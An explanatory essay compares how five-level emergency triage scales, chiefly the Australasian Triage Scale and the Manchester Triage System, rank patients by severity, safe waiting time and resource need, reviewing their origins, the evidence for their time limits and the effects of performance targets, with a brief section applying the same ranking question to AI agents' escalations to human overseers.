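# Severity, maximum safe waiting time and resource need as ranking criteria in five-level triage scales, and for AI agents' escalations

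## What triage scales rank, and three criteria for ranking

Triage means sorting patients by priority when more people need care than the staff can treat at once. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and army surgeons practised triage in the French revolutionary wars of the 1790s. It reached emergency departments much later, in the United States in the 1950s, according to Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues (2011) in *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*. They also note that a department without a queue does not need triage.

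In a modern emergency department, a triage nurse usually does this work and is in most cases the first clinician the patient meets. Under the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024), the nurse looks at the patient's general appearance, establishes the presenting problem, checks airway, breathing and circulation, takes vital signs and a history where they are relevant to the decision, and assigns a level. If the patient proves to need urgent intervention, the nurse stops assessing and assigns the level at once. Few patients have a diagnosis at this stage. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine (ACEM), which developed the Australian scale, expects the whole assessment to take no more than two to five minutes.

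The best-known scales have five levels, with level 1 for patients who cannot wait. The number five came from watching what Australian triage nurses did after an assessment. In *Emergency department triage revisited* (2010), FitzGerald, Jelinek and colleagues recall that the nurses tended to do one of five things: call a doctor and begin resuscitation, give the patient to the next free doctor, put the file at the front of the waiting list, put it in the list in order, or suggest that the patient seek help elsewhere or at another time. Each level stands for an action, so they see no use for a continuous score. They also report that raters agree more often when using five categories than when using three.

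FitzGerald and colleagues warn that if doctors see every level 2 patient before any level 3 patient, and so on down the list, then on a busy enough day they may never reach the patients at the bottom. One safeguard is a maximum waiting time, the longest wait a scale recommends for a level before assessment or treatment starts.

Nurses can make two kinds of triage error. Undertriage is assigning a level less urgent than the case warrants, so the patient waits longer than is safe. Overtriage is assigning a level more urgent than the case warrants, which helps that patient but lengthens the wait of everyone the patient overtakes. Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* describes a study of more than 5 million visits to 21 hospitals, in which researchers classed 28.9 per cent as overtriaged and 3.3 per cent as undertriaged. These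 figures depend on each patient having a correct level, and FitzGerald and colleagues doubt that one exists. They argue that triage has no gold standard, so decisions can only be compared with outcomes and with those of other raters.

The Department of Health and Aged Care also tells nurses to disregard how busy the emergency department is when they assign a level. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for the main American scale, describes colleagues pressing nurses to downgrade patients because the department is full, and calls the practice dangerous but not uncommon. The level is supposed to describe the patient, whereas the number of free beds affects how long the patient will actually wait.

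### Severity, urgency and resource need

A triage level combines a good deal of information into one number, and the scales' designers made different choices about what to include. Severity is how bad the outcome could be, regardless of timing. Urgency is how much the outcome worsens if help is delayed. Resource need is the amount of testing, treatment or staff effort a case is likely to take. The Department of Health and Aged Care makes similar distinctions in more clinical terms. It defines "severity" as how deranged the organs or the body's functions are, and its "complexity" covers the medical, social and psychological difficulties that affect how many resources a patient will need.

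High severity, a short safe waiting time and high resource need often occur together. Someone in cardiac arrest is gravely ill, cannot wait, and will occupy a whole team. But they are separate criteria, because some patients rank high on one and low on another.

FitzGerald and colleagues describe two patients. One has terminal cancer and needs comfort, dignity and privacy, but little that a doctor does will change the outcome. The other has a dislocated knee that is compromising the circulation. The injury is limited, but it may do permanent damage if treated late, and putting the joint back quickly relieves pain and improves the outcome. A patient with three weeks of dull abdominal pain and normal vital signs illustrates resource need. Nothing suggests that a few hours' wait would matter, but a doctor will probably want blood tests, an ultrasound scan and a surgeon's opinion before deciding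 whether the patient can go home.

| Patient | Severity | How harm grows with waiting | Resource need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal cancer | Very high: death | Hardly at all over the next hours, provided pain is under control | Modest: comfort and a quiet room |
| Dislocated knee with poor circulation | Limited at first, but possibly lasting damage to the leg | Steeply, then levelling off once the damage is permanent | Moderate: relocation, probably under sedation, and imaging |
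| Stable abdominal pain | Probably low, though not yet certain | Hardly at all over hours, perhaps more over days or weeks | High: laboratory tests, a scan and a specialist |

On a graph of harm against waiting time, severity is how high the line can get, and urgency is how steeply it climbs. The cancer patient's line is high and nearly flat, while the knee patient's line starts much lower and rises fast. Resource need does not appear on the graph because it describes what the case will require of the staff, not what waiting does to the patient.

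The order of the queue changes with the criterion. The cancer patient goes first by severity, but being seen early helps that patient very little, and the knee patient may suffer permanent damage while waiting. The knee patient goes first by urgency, and the other two nearly tie. The patient with abdominal pain stands out by resource need, but it is unclear whether needing more resources should move a patient up or down the queue. The Emergency Severity Index, now owned by the Emergency Nurses Association, gives stable patients a more urgent level if they are likely to need more types of resource, but one could as easily argue for treating the quick cases first.

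FitzGerald and colleagues say triage should give patients care appropriate to their clinical need, which they call clinical justice, and use the department efficiently. Ranking by urgency mostly serves clinical justice, while estimating resource need mostly serves efficiency. The Emergency Nurses Association says its resource estimate is meant to get the right patient to the right resources at the right place and time, which is partly about where patients go and only partly about who goes first. The manuscript *A New Triage System for Emergency Departments* makes a stronger case for resource need. In its analytic and simulation models, calibrated with hospital data, adding an early estimate of complexity to urgency improved both patient safety and efficiency compared with ranking by urgency alone. A model is weaker evidence than a trial on patients, but the result is a reason not to dismiss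 resource need as a convenience for managers.

The patient in the cancer example is not urgent as far as survival goes, but the Department of Health and Aged Care defines urgency to include preventing "further pain and suffering" as well as deterioration. If the same patient arrives in severe pain, each hour in the waiting room adds harm that a nurse or doctor could have prevented, so the case becomes urgent. Anyone ranking cases by harm therefore has to decide first what counts as harm.

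Severity and urgency are more closely related than some definitions suggest. The Department of Health and Ageing's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2009), the previous edition of the Australian training material, calls urgency "independent of the severity or complexity of an illness or injury". That seems too strong, because the same kit later treats urgency as a function of clinical risk and the severity of symptoms. FitzGerald and colleagues also list severity among the things that make a case urgent, along with the nature of the illness, the effect of time on the outcome, and whether treatment can remedy the condition. The last of these matters a lot here. If nobody could put the knee back into place, the patient would be worse off, but the case would be less urgent, apart from the pain.

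Across a whole department the two criteria mostly agree, so a nurse who ranked patients by severity alone would often get the order right. When researchers tested an early Australian scale over twelve months at one hospital, patients in more urgent levels had worse scores on separate measures of trauma and asthma severity, and higher mortality. But exceptions are common enough to matter. FitzGerald and colleagues cite Australian figures in which hospitals admitted 16 per cent of patients in category 4 and 5 per cent of those in category 5, the two least urgent levels. Nurses had judged that these patients could wait, but some were ill enough to need a hospital bed.

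FitzGerald and colleagues also count family circumstances and the resources available for treatment among the influences on urgency, and they would treat a small child in pain as more urgent than an adult. Including resources seems to conflict with the instruction to nurses to ignore how busy the department is. The two may be compatible if "resources" means the treatment that the hospital can offer the patient, regardless of how many doctors are free that evening, but FitzGerald and colleagues do not make this distinction.

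### The trouble with "acuity"

Much of the triage literature uses the word "acuity", which can refer to any of the three criteria. The Department of Health and Aged Care uses it as a synonym for urgency. ACEM uses "treatment acuity" as the heading for its maximum waiting times, so there it is a number of minutes. The Emergency Nurses Association bases acuity on the patient's stability and risk of deterioration, then ranks the acuity of stable patients by the number of resources they are predicted to need. By that definition, the patient with abdominal pain has a higher acuity than someone who needs only a prescription, even if waiting would harm neither of them.

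The meaning of "acuity" varies further outside triage. The *Welsh Levels of Care E-Learning Program*, a course for health staff, defines it as the intensity of nursing care a patient requires, with severity and workload as its two attributes. A ward manager using this definition could correctly give a patient a high acuity while a triage nurse trained in Australia correctly gives the same patient a low one.

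Specialists also sometimes conflate urgency with severity or complexity. Farrohknia and colleagues define triage as the rating of clinical urgency, but a few sentences later they describe triage scales as a way to match waiting times to the severity of the patient's condition. The Department of Health and Ageing says a valid scale measures urgency, not severity or complexity, yet its own summary of the Australian scale lists "significant complexity" as a ground for category 4. ACEM is stricter, saying that its scale describes only clinical urgency and that hospitals need separate measures for severity, complexity and workload.

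This matters when comparing hospitals or scales, because two departments with the same "acuity" may have quite different patients. It is safest to use "acuity" to mean only the priority level that a scale assigns, without assuming which criteria determined it.

### Where the four scales came from

Three of the four most influential scales share an origin. Box Hill Hospital in Melbourne introduced a triage system in the 1970s that grew from three categories to five. Ipswich Hospital in Queensland modified it in the 1980s and had the nurse judge how soon a doctor should see the patient, on a range from seconds to days. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine adopted the result in 1994 as the National Triage Scale, then revised it and renamed it the Australasian Triage Scale in 2000. The Manchester Triage System in Britain and the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, both developed in the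 1990s, drew on this Australian work, though their designers relied more on structured guidance for each presenting complaint. The Emergency Severity Index has a separate origin. Two American emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, conceived it in 1998, and two university hospitals began using it in 1999. It sets no waiting times, which the Emergency Nurses Association regards as a major difference from the other three. In the United States, 94 per cent of emergency departments use it.

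### The same choice for AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An escalation is an agent's request for a human decision, answer or intervention, and the overseer is the person who responds. When agents send more escalations than their overseers can handle at once, the overseers need a rule for which to answer first. They could rank escalations by how much harm might follow, how soon that harm would occur, or how much effort the answer will take.

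## The Australasian Triage Scale: how long a patient may safely wait

Forero and Nugus's *Literature Review on the Australasian Triage Scale (ATS)* (2011), commissioned by ACEM, describes the triage nurse's task as completing the sentence "This patient should wait for assessment and treatment no longer than…". The nurse has five possible answers, from no wait to two hours. ACEM's *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* (2023) pairs each answer with a performance threshold, the percentage of patients in that category whose assessment and treatment should begin within that time.

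| Category | Name in official statistics | Maximum wait | Threshold | Main description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resuscitation | Immediate | 100% | Immediately life-threatening |
| 2 | Emergency | 10 minutes | 80% | Imminently life-threatening |
| 3 | Urgent | 30 minutes | 75% | Potentially life-threatening |
| 4 | Semi-urgent | 60 minutes | 70% | Potentially serious |
| 5 | Non-urgent | 120 minutes | 70% | Less urgent |

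The waiting time starts at the patient's first recorded contact with the department's staff, so time spent in line before that does not count. It usually ends when the doctor responsible for the patient first sees them, though a nurse can also end it by starting treatment under an approved protocol. The limit therefore covers only the wait for care to begin and does not depend on how long the care will take.

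ACEM's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023) explain what the limits mean. For categories 1 to 4, ACEM assumes that delay beyond the limit may affect the clinical outcome. The two-hour limit for category 5 is only "a standard for service provision". Someone who has come for a repeat prescription will be no sicker after just over two hours, but ACEM thinks a hospital should not keep people waiting that long.

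Even for the first four categories, ACEM claims only that the outcome may suffer if a patient waits past the limit, not that patients are safe before it and in danger after it. The limit doesn't show how harm changes with waiting time. Two category 3 patients have the same 30-minute limit, although another half hour might lead one to lose a limb and do the other very little harm.

### What earns a patient a shorter wait

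The nurse chooses a category by comparing the patient with a list of descriptors, which are signs, symptoms and situations that ACEM considers typical of each level. Most describe danger to life or to an organ. Cardiac arrest and a prolonged seizure are in category 1, chest pain that is probably cardiac is in category 2, and a head injury with a brief loss of consciousness is in category 3. ACEM also gives several other grounds for a short wait, some of which don't concern how ill the patient is.

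One of these is time-critical treatment. A patient belongs in category 2 if a treatment such as a clot-dissolving drug or an antidote could make a significant difference, but only if it starts within minutes. This probably explains why the list for category 2 includes an acid splash in the eye and suspected testicular torsion, in which a twisted testicle loses its blood supply. Like the dislocated knee, both are urgent because treatment works only if it starts soon. Neither is likely to kill the patient, so a scale based on danger to life would place both much lower.

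Pain is another reason to limit a patient's wait. ACEM holds that "humane practice" requires staff to relieve very severe pain within 10 minutes, severe discomfort within 30 and lesser discomfort within an hour. The limit for a patient in pain is closer to a judgement about how much suffering a hospital may reasonably leave untreated while it treats other patients. It cannot be a safe waiting time in the usual sense, because untreated pain does harm from the first minute.

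Some descriptors concern the patient's situation or the safety of others. A child at risk of abuse goes into category 3 even without a serious injury. A patient with a severe behavioural disorder who poses an immediate threat of dangerous violence goes into category 1, and the violence may harm staff or other patients.

ACEM lists "significant complexity or severity" as a separate reason for placing a patient in category 4. It applies to patients who are likely to need a complicated work-up, a specialist's opinion or a hospital bed. This is the only descriptor in the scale that lets expected resource need shorten a patient's wait, and it fits poorly with ACEM's position that the scale measures urgency alone. ACEM's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2016) contained both this descriptor and a sentence stating that clinical urgency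 "is not synonymous with complexity or severity". The 2023 version keeps the descriptor but omits that sentence.

ACEM does not explain why complexity should count. The reason may be efficiency, since a patient who will need hours of tests ought to start them early. Or complexity may be a proxy for urgency, if the need for a hospital bed is a sign of danger that the nurse cannot yet see. Either way, the effect is small, because complexity can move a patient from the two-hour limit to the one-hour limit but no further.

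The Department of Health and Aged Care separates the criteria more clearly in its training kit, using definitions from Forero and Nugus's review. The review takes two examples from work by Nagree and colleagues. An older patient with a broken limb may be able to wait, but can need a physiotherapist, an occupational therapist and a social worker to get home safely. A young patient with a fever and a rash needs a doctor quickly, because the cause might be meningococcal septicaemia, a blood infection that can kill within hours. Once the doctor has ruled that out, the patient can often go home. Ranking by waiting time puts the young patient first, even though the older one will take up far more of the hospital's time.

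### One urgent feature is enough

Many patients match descriptors in more than one category. ACEM assigns the category by the most urgent feature, so the patient gets the shortest time limit attached to any of their features.

A case in the Department of Health and Aged Care's kit illustrates the rule. A 20-year-old man has had a seizure after a day of drinking. A patient who is alert again after a seizure belongs in category 3, but this man is drowsy and does not know where he is. The kit places him in category 2 because drowsiness is a category 2 feature, even though his score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a 15-point measure of consciousness, is 13 and ACEM's descriptor strictly requires a score below 13. This is consistent with ACEM's advice to treat the descriptors as indicative, never to rely on a physiological measurement alone, and to be cautious when in doubt.

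The rule makes triage fast, because a nurse who finds a category 2 feature does not need to weigh it against reassuring signs. Ignoring those signs also causes some overtriage. The rule's weakness is that features do not add up, so under a strict reading, a patient with four separate category 4 problems is still in category 4.

The kit addresses this with "red flags", risk factors such as extreme age or medical history that raise urgency in combination with the presenting problem. One example is a 69-year-old man with worsening abdominal pain, a temperature of 38.1 degrees and a pulse of 99. He takes two drugs that can suppress the immune system and hide the signs of infection. The kit therefore treats his readings as significant, though they might not worry a nurse much in another patient, and tells the nurse to consider sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. No formula covers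 such combinations, so the nurse has to judge how urgent they are.

A category can change while the patient waits. ACEM tells staff to triage a patient again if their condition changes or new information affects the urgency. It does not list exceeding the time limit as a reason, although the Department of Health and Aged Care advises nurses to know their emergency department's policy on patients who have waited past the limit. Without such a policy, a category 4 patient who has waited three hours and looks no worse remains in category 4.

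The limits only partly determine the order of the queue. Suppose a category 5 patient has waited 115 minutes when a category 3 patient arrives. The first has 5 minutes left and the second has 30. An earliest-deadline rule, which is standard in scheduling theory, would call the category 5 patient next. But ACEM's stated aim is to treat patients in order of clinical urgency, and it wants departments to deploy staff so that they meet the thresholds progressively from category 1 down to category 5, so the category 3 patient goes first. The limit is therefore a weak safeguard for patients at the bottom of the list, and the foreword to Forero and Nugus's review describes long delays in category 5 as a potential misuse of the scale.

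ACEM allows exceptions. When a department is overcrowded, staff should protect performance in the more urgent categories unless the potential severity of cases, or the efficient streaming of patients into separate queues, makes another arrangement a better use of staff. Whoever is running the department can therefore consider severity and efficiency after the nurse has assigned a category.

### The evidence for the time limits

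ACEM asked Forero and Nugus to look for evidence that the maximum waiting times and the thresholds were valid. Their searches on that question and on the scale's general validity found 181 papers, about 30 of them relevant to the time limits. They found no study that directly validated the times and thresholds, only indirect evidence. Triage categories are related to time-sensitive conditions, and there is limited evidence for using the times as a basis for thresholds.

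They were more positive about the scale as a ranking, concluding that it is valid for distinguishing degrees of urgency and that it is reliable in categories 1 and 2 but less so in categories 3 to 5. The evidence for the middle of the scale is mixed. They report that outcomes generally do not differ significantly between categories 3 and 4, but they also cite a study by Doherty and colleagues of three hospitals in New South Wales, which found significant differences in death rates among categories 2, 3 and 4.

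Neither result does much to support the particular numbers. If category 2 patients die more often than category 3 patients, that is a reason to see them first, but not to choose a limit of 10 minutes over 5 or 20. To defend the 30-minute limit, a researcher would have to show that category 3 patients do worse when they wait longer than 30 minutes, which is hard. Researchers cannot ethically assign sick people to long waits at random. Hospital records can mislead because staff tend to bring forward the patients who look worst, so the patients with the shortest waits may also have the worst outcomes.

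Doherty and colleagues found that category 3 had the most deaths after admission, whereas in earlier published figures category 4 had the most. These counts are high partly because the middle categories contain many patients. They are also equally consistent with two explanations, that a grave illness can sometimes wait half an hour and that nurses were undertriaging some dangerously ill patients, and death counts alone cannot distinguish between them.

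Errors by nurses add to the uncertainty. In a study by Considine and colleagues, which Forero and Nugus cite, nurses triaged written and computer-based scenarios and chose the expected category in 61 per cent of decisions, a more urgent one in 18 per cent and a less urgent one in 21 per cent. Between categories 2 and 5, a change of one category doubles or triples the time limit, or cuts it to a half or a third, so a limit in whole minutes looks far more exact than the judgement used to set it. However, most of the Australian reliability studies in the review predate national training, and Forero and Nugus report some evidence that training has made decisions more consistent.

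ACEM kept the same five limits in its 2016 and 2023 guidelines. It bases the descriptors on research "where possible" and on expert consensus. The limits are best read as reasonable professional estimates, and there is more support for the order of the categories than for the exact waiting times.

### When a clinical limit becomes a target

Australian governments use these limits to judge hospitals. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), the national health statistics agency, counts a patient as "seen on time" if care begins within the limit for the patient's category. VAHI's *Patients treated by urgency category* reports similar figures for the state of Victoria, by hospital and urgency category. The Canadian scale also has percentage targets.

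Australian public hospitals saw 67 per cent of emergency patients on time in 2024–25, according to AIHW's *Emergency department care*. They saw 100 per cent of category 1 patients on time but only 68 per cent of those in category 2, where ACEM's threshold is 80 per cent. Category 2 accounted for 18 per cent of patients, and a rough calculation gives a rate of about two thirds for categories 3 to 5 together. That is below the lowest of ACEM's thresholds for those categories, so hospitals must have missed at least one of them nationally.

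Performance has worsened over the past decade, after improving earlier. Department of Health and Aged Care figures put the overall rate at 69 per cent for larger hospitals in 2005–06. It rose from 70 per cent in 2010–11 to 75 per cent in 2013–14, according to The Senior's *Emergency department stats released*, and has since declined. ACEM compares the latest category 2 rate with 77 per cent a decade earlier.

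National averages also hide large differences. AIHW's *Waiting times overview* gives a rate of 63 per cent for "public acute group A" hospitals and 89 per cent for "other" hospitals. Medical Forum's *WA patients wait the longest in emergency departments* reports an overall rate of 46 per cent in Western Australia. Rolfe's *Western Australia's hospital emergency wait times exposed in new report* gives a rate of only 29 per cent for patients there with a 30-minute limit.

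These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on how nurses distribute patients among the categories. News Wire's *NZ emergency departments hit record 1.4 million visits a year* (2026) reports that in New Zealand, which uses the same scale, the share of patients in categories 1 to 3 rose from 55 per cent in 2015–16 to 66 per cent in 2024–25. Such a shift lowers the on-time rate even if nobody waits longer, because more patients have short limits. The increase might mean that patients are sicker or that nurses have become more cautious.

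The on-time figures also depend on the counting rules. Aristotle Metadata, a registry of data definitions, records that "immediately" means two minutes or less for reporting purposes. It records that the figures leave out patients who did not wait for a health professional, so someone who leaves unseen after four hours does not count as late.

Using the limit as a target also affects which patient a hospital benefits from seeing first. If only one doctor is free and two similar category 3 patients, whose limit is 30 minutes, have waited 28 and 45 minutes, seeing the first improves the hospital's figures. The second has already missed the limit, so the figures will be the same whether that patient waits another five minutes or another three hours. Yet the second patient has at least as strong a clinical claim to be seen first, and the harm from waiting continues to grow after 30 minutes.

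A hospital that is late for many category 3 patients would also improve its percentage if nurses placed some of them in category 4, where the limit is twice as long. This gives managers an interest in which category the nurse chooses, though it is not evidence that hospitals move patients this way.

ACEM describes some category 2 patients as facing a potential threat to life or organ failure if they are not treated within 10 minutes, yet its 80 per cent threshold allows one in five category 2 patients to wait longer. That is disturbing if the limit really marks the edge of safety. The threshold can plausibly be defended on the grounds that emergencies arrive in clusters, that no affordable level of staffing would meet the limit every time, and that the 10 minutes contain some margin. If so, the threshold reflects what hospitals can manage as well as what patients need.

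Even when a department meets the limit, it may also treat patients within a category unfairly. Forero and Nugus describe research by Dutch and colleagues that compared patients with matched controls. Patients with dislocations, fractures or palpitations waited less time than their controls, while those with dizziness, constipation or back pain, which staff disliked, waited longer.

Targets can also encourage real improvements. Ieraci and colleagues evaluated a "fast track" that separated patients by complexity and gave the simpler cases dedicated senior staff. The average wait fell from 55 to 32 minutes, the proportion of patients seen on time rose from 59 to 77 per cent, and the proportion who left without treatment fell from 6 to 3 per cent. The hospital met its urgency-based waiting targets more often by organising part of its work around resource need, which suggests that one department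 can use the two criteria for different purposes.

Much of the delay is outside the triage nurse's control. The Department of Health and Aged Care notes that the scale was not designed for benchmarking, and that time to treatment reflects the department's performance and, in part, the whole hospital's. When the wards are full, admitted patients stay in emergency beds, leaving none for new arrivals. ACEM reports that 30 per cent of patients who needed admission left the emergency department within four hours, down from 49 per cent ten years earlier.

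For reasons like these, Forero and Nugus see a case for separating maximum waiting times from measures of organisational performance, and they recommend separate measures of quality. ACEM has moved only slightly in that direction. Its 2016 guideline stated that a department meets the performance indicator for each patient it sees within the limit. The 2023 guideline omits that statement, but the thresholds remain in ACEM's policy.

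New Zealand's national target instead covers the whole visit. Hospitals should admit, treat or discharge patients within six hours, and they did so for 76.3 per cent of patients between April and June 2026, according to the New Zealand Government's *Health targets* (2026). Because the limit is the same for everyone, a hospital cannot improve its result by changing a patient's category. But it could meet the target even if a stroke patient waited 40 minutes to see a doctor.

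## The Manchester Triage System: signs and symptoms first, target times second

A nurse using the Manchester Triage System works down a chart of signs and symptoms until one fits the patient. That sign or symptom determines the level, and the hospital sets the target time for each level. The nurse does not estimate a safe wait, whereas a triage nurse in Australia judges how long the patient can wait, using a list of descriptors as a guide.

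The Manchester Triage System began in November 1994, when a group of senior emergency doctors and nurses set out to fix what the system's manual, *Emergency Triage* (Mackway-Jones, Marsden and Windle, 2006), calls "the muddle that was triage in Manchester". The only common approach in the 1980s structured the nurse's interview but gave no guidance on which level to choose, so decisions varied from nurse to nurse. The group published its method in 1996. *Manchester Triage System* (Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad, 2026) reports that at least 90 per cent of emergency departments in the United Kingdom later used the method.

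The designers considered having the nurse assign each patient a diagnosis or a destination, but chose a priority instead. They thought a triage interview was too short for an accurate diagnosis, and that even an accurate one would not determine the order of the queue. In their example, patients with a sprained ankle may arrive in severe, moderate or no pain, and the designers wanted their priorities to differ accordingly.

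### From a complaint to a level

The nurse first chooses the chart that matches the patient's main complaint. The 2006 edition had 50 charts, and the current version has 53. Most cover a symptom or an injury, such as headache or burns, but others are for "worried parent" and "apparently drunk". Many patients fit more than one chart, so the designers tried to keep the charts consistent enough that the choice would make little difference. For example, someone who feels unwell with a headache and a stiff neck should get the same level from the "unwell adult", "neck pain" and "headache" charts.

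Each chart lists discriminators, the signs and symptoms that place a patient at a given level, under the colours red, orange, yellow, green and blue. The nurse starts at red and works down to the first discriminator that fits, so every patient counts as an emergency until the nurse rules that out. Mackway-Jones and colleagues report that this takes 30 to 60 seconds on average in Portugal, which adopted the system nationally in 2001.

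Some discriminators apply only to certain complaints, while general ones lead to the same level on every chart where they appear. The manual covers six kinds of general discriminator, shown here for adults.

| General discriminator | Red | Orange | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life threat | Threatened airway, inadequate breathing or shock | | | | |
| Haemorrhage | Rapidly fatal unless stopped | Heavy despite direct pressure | Slight but continuing despite pressure | Any other bleeding | |
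| Pain | | Severe | Moderate | Mild and recent | |
| Consciousness | Having a seizure now | Not fully alert | Was unconscious earlier | | |
| Temperature | | Above 41°C or below 35°C | Above 38.5°C | Above 37.5°C | |
| Acuteness of onset | | | | Began within the past 7 days | Began earlier |

Some signs place children at a more urgent level than adults. An unresponsive child is red, whereas an unresponsive adult who is not having a seizure is orange. A temperature above 38.5°C makes a child orange but an adult yellow.

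Acuteness of onset separates only the green category from the blue. Mackway-Jones and colleagues admit that this is slightly controversial, but argue that a patient who has had a problem for more than a week and has no other discriminator can wait up to four hours without clinical risk. In effect, the nurse uses the past week as evidence of how fast the harm is growing.

Suppose a woman arrives with a sharp pain on one side of her chest that began yesterday and gets worse when she breathes in. The red discriminators on the chest pain chart are a compromised airway, inadequate breathing and shock, and she has none of them. The orange ones are severe pain, cardiac pain, sudden shortness of breath and an abnormal pulse. Cardiac pain is typically a dull, heavy pain in the centre of the chest that spreads to the left arm or neck. An abnormal pulse in an adult is irregular, below 60 or above 100.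 Her pain is bearable and not cardiac in character, she is not short of breath and her pulse is a regular 88, so the nurse moves on to yellow. The first yellow discriminator is pleuritic pain, a sharp, localised chest pain that worsens with breathing or coughing. This matches her pain, so the nurse stops and records "chest pain, pleuritic pain, urgent".

The other yellow discriminators are moderate pain, persistent vomiting and a significant cardiac history. With no yellow discriminator, she would have been green for vomiting, recent mild pain or any other recent problem, and blue if no discriminator on the chart applied. A pulse of 104 would have made her orange, even if it was that high only because she had hurried in from the car park.

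Like the Australian scale, the Manchester system does not add features together, so the woman would still be yellow if she also had a cardiac history and kept vomiting. Zaloznik Djordjevic and colleagues contrast this with the National Early Warning Score, which combines several vital signs into a total. They think such a score may detect early deterioration better, although it lacks the context of the patient's complaint. Manchester nurses can override the chart if they document their reasons, but the reviewers note that departments do not always encourage this.

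Sometimes the nurse cannot take every measurement at once. Many charts therefore have a "risk limit", the lowest priority a patient may receive until the observations are complete. On the "crying baby" chart, the limit lies between orange and yellow, so the nurse must rule out every red and orange discriminator before assigning a baby to yellow, green or blue.

The discriminators reflect both severity and urgency. Shock is a sign of both, but in other cases the deciding factor is whether early treatment would help. Mackway-Jones and colleagues say they deliberately rank conditions such as heart attack highly because patients may benefit from early intervention. In 2006 they added "acute neurological deficit", a loss of function, such as limb weakness, that began within the past 24 hours. They placed it at orange, partly because doctors could now restore blood flow to the brain after some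 strokes. This made strokes more urgent, though no more severe, because a patient who waited too long might now miss a useful treatment.

Later versions have changed the charts more than the method. Zaloznik Djordjevic and colleagues describe discriminators arranged in the usual order of an emergency examination, starting with the airway and breathing, and mention "aortic pain", which is not on the 2006 chest pain chart. *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System* (Gräff, Berger and colleagues, 2026), a study of a hospital in Bonn, reports that the changes between 2014 and 2023 were mainly new charts for children.

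### Where the target times came from

The designers based the target times on existing practice. They reviewed the triage schemes hospitals already used, looked for common ground, and agreed on five levels, each with a maximum time to first contact with the treating clinician. Emergency doctors and nurses then drew on this work at national meetings to develop a United Kingdom scale. The manual prints four of the earlier schemes as a representative sample.

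| Level | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | UK scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, red, immediate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 minutes |
| 2, orange, very urgent | Under 15 | Under 10 | 5–10 | Under 10 | 10 minutes |
| 3, yellow, urgent | No such level | Under 60 | 30–60 | No such level | 60 minutes |
| 4, green, standard | Under 120 | Under 120 | No such level | No such level | 120 minutes |
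| 5, blue, non-urgent | Under 240 | No limit | No limit | No limit | 240 minutes |

The four hospitals nearly agreed on the top two levels. Only one set a limit for the lowest level, 240 minutes, which is also the limit in the national scale. One of the others labelled its lowest level "delay acceptable".

Building on existing practice probably made the scale easier for hospitals to accept, but it does not show that the waits are safe. The limits for levels 3 to 5 are also exactly twice the Australian ones. The two scales sort patients differently, so this does not prove either set wrong, but it is hard to believe that both measure how long patients can safely wait.

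Mackway-Jones and colleagues write that hospitals set the target times locally, "influenced by politics as much as medicine", particularly at the lower priorities. The third edition of the Manchester Triage Group's *Emergency Triage*, updated in 2023, gives the same five times and the same warning. The 2006 preface explains that politicians and managers had become concerned about long waits among less urgent patients, who are the majority in most departments, and that some people blamed triage for delays that the preface attributes to a lack of resources. It makes sense that politics has more influence at the bottom of the scale, because if another hour does a blue patient almost no harm, there is little medical reason to prefer a limit of three hours to one of four.

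The times vary in practice. The German version uses 0, 10, 30, 90 and 120 minutes (Bienzeisler, Becker and colleagues, 2024, *The Effects of Displaying the Time Targets of the Manchester Triage System*). Merano Hospital in Italy, the setting for *Comparing the National Early Warning Score and the Manchester Triage System*, keeps the 240-minute limit for level 5. The emergency department in *Performance of the Manchester triage system in older emergency department patients* does not use the blue level. With the same symptoms, the woman with pleuritic pain would have a target of 60 minutes under the original scale and 30 minutes in Germany.

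German departments also use the target as a safeguard. Once a patient has waited past it, a nurse must triage the patient again.

Bienzeisler and colleagues studied whether doctors should see the target times. A hospital in Wolfsburg replaced a screen showing each patient's target with a list of patients in order of priority, which flagged patients only after their target had passed. The researchers compared about 34,700 visits before the change with about 10,500 afterwards. The median wait from triage to treatment rose from 39 to 41 minutes, and the share of patients seen late rose from 28 to 31 per cent. But orange patients waited about half as long as before, in a model that allowed for crowding and the time of day. The researchers conclude that a priority list is better, because visible targets may encourage doctors to meet the target at the expense of sicker patients.

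The study is suggestive, but it was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital. Nurses put 0.6 per cent of patients in the orange category before the change and 1.8 per cent after it, so the two groups may not have been equally ill. The hospital also switched from paper charts to electronic ones, and the second period covered only autumn and winter.

### Priority and management

Mackway-Jones and colleagues distinguish clinical priority from clinical management. To set the priority, the nurse needs only enough information to choose one of five levels. Management is what the department then does, and it can depend on the time of day, the staff on duty and the number of free beds. These factors may affect when a doctor sees the patient, but they do not change the priority.

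Treatment streams are the clearest case. A department may give minor injuries their own staff and queue, which often moves faster than the main one. Priority then decides the order within each stream but not between them. A green patient with a cut finger may be treated before a yellow patient with abdominal pain, even though both have the correct level. The manual also suggests a treatment area for each combination of chart and level, which takes resource need into account, but only after the nurse has set the priority.

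Within a stream, staff normally take patients by level and then by time of arrival. The manual gives many reasons for departing from this order. A tired child may be impossible to examine later in the night. Older patients can develop pressure damage after half an hour on a hospital trolley. Staff should not give aggressive patients priority "just because they shout louder", but they may treat and discharge them quickly for the sake of everyone else in the waiting room.

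One of these exceptions concerns service time, which is how long a case occupies the person handling it. Mackway-Jones and colleagues think that when few clinicians are on duty overnight, it may be appropriate for a clinician to see a few "quick" cases before starting a long one with a higher priority. This can spare several people a long wait while delaying one person briefly. Mackway-Jones and colleagues do not say how urgent the long case can be before this becomes unsafe, so the clinician has to judge.

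Keeping the two decisions separate helps keep delays visible in the figures. As with the Australian categories, a nurse who chose a less urgent level because too few doctors were available would hide the delay. Auditors can also check whether the nurse chose a suitable chart and discriminator without knowing how busy the department was.

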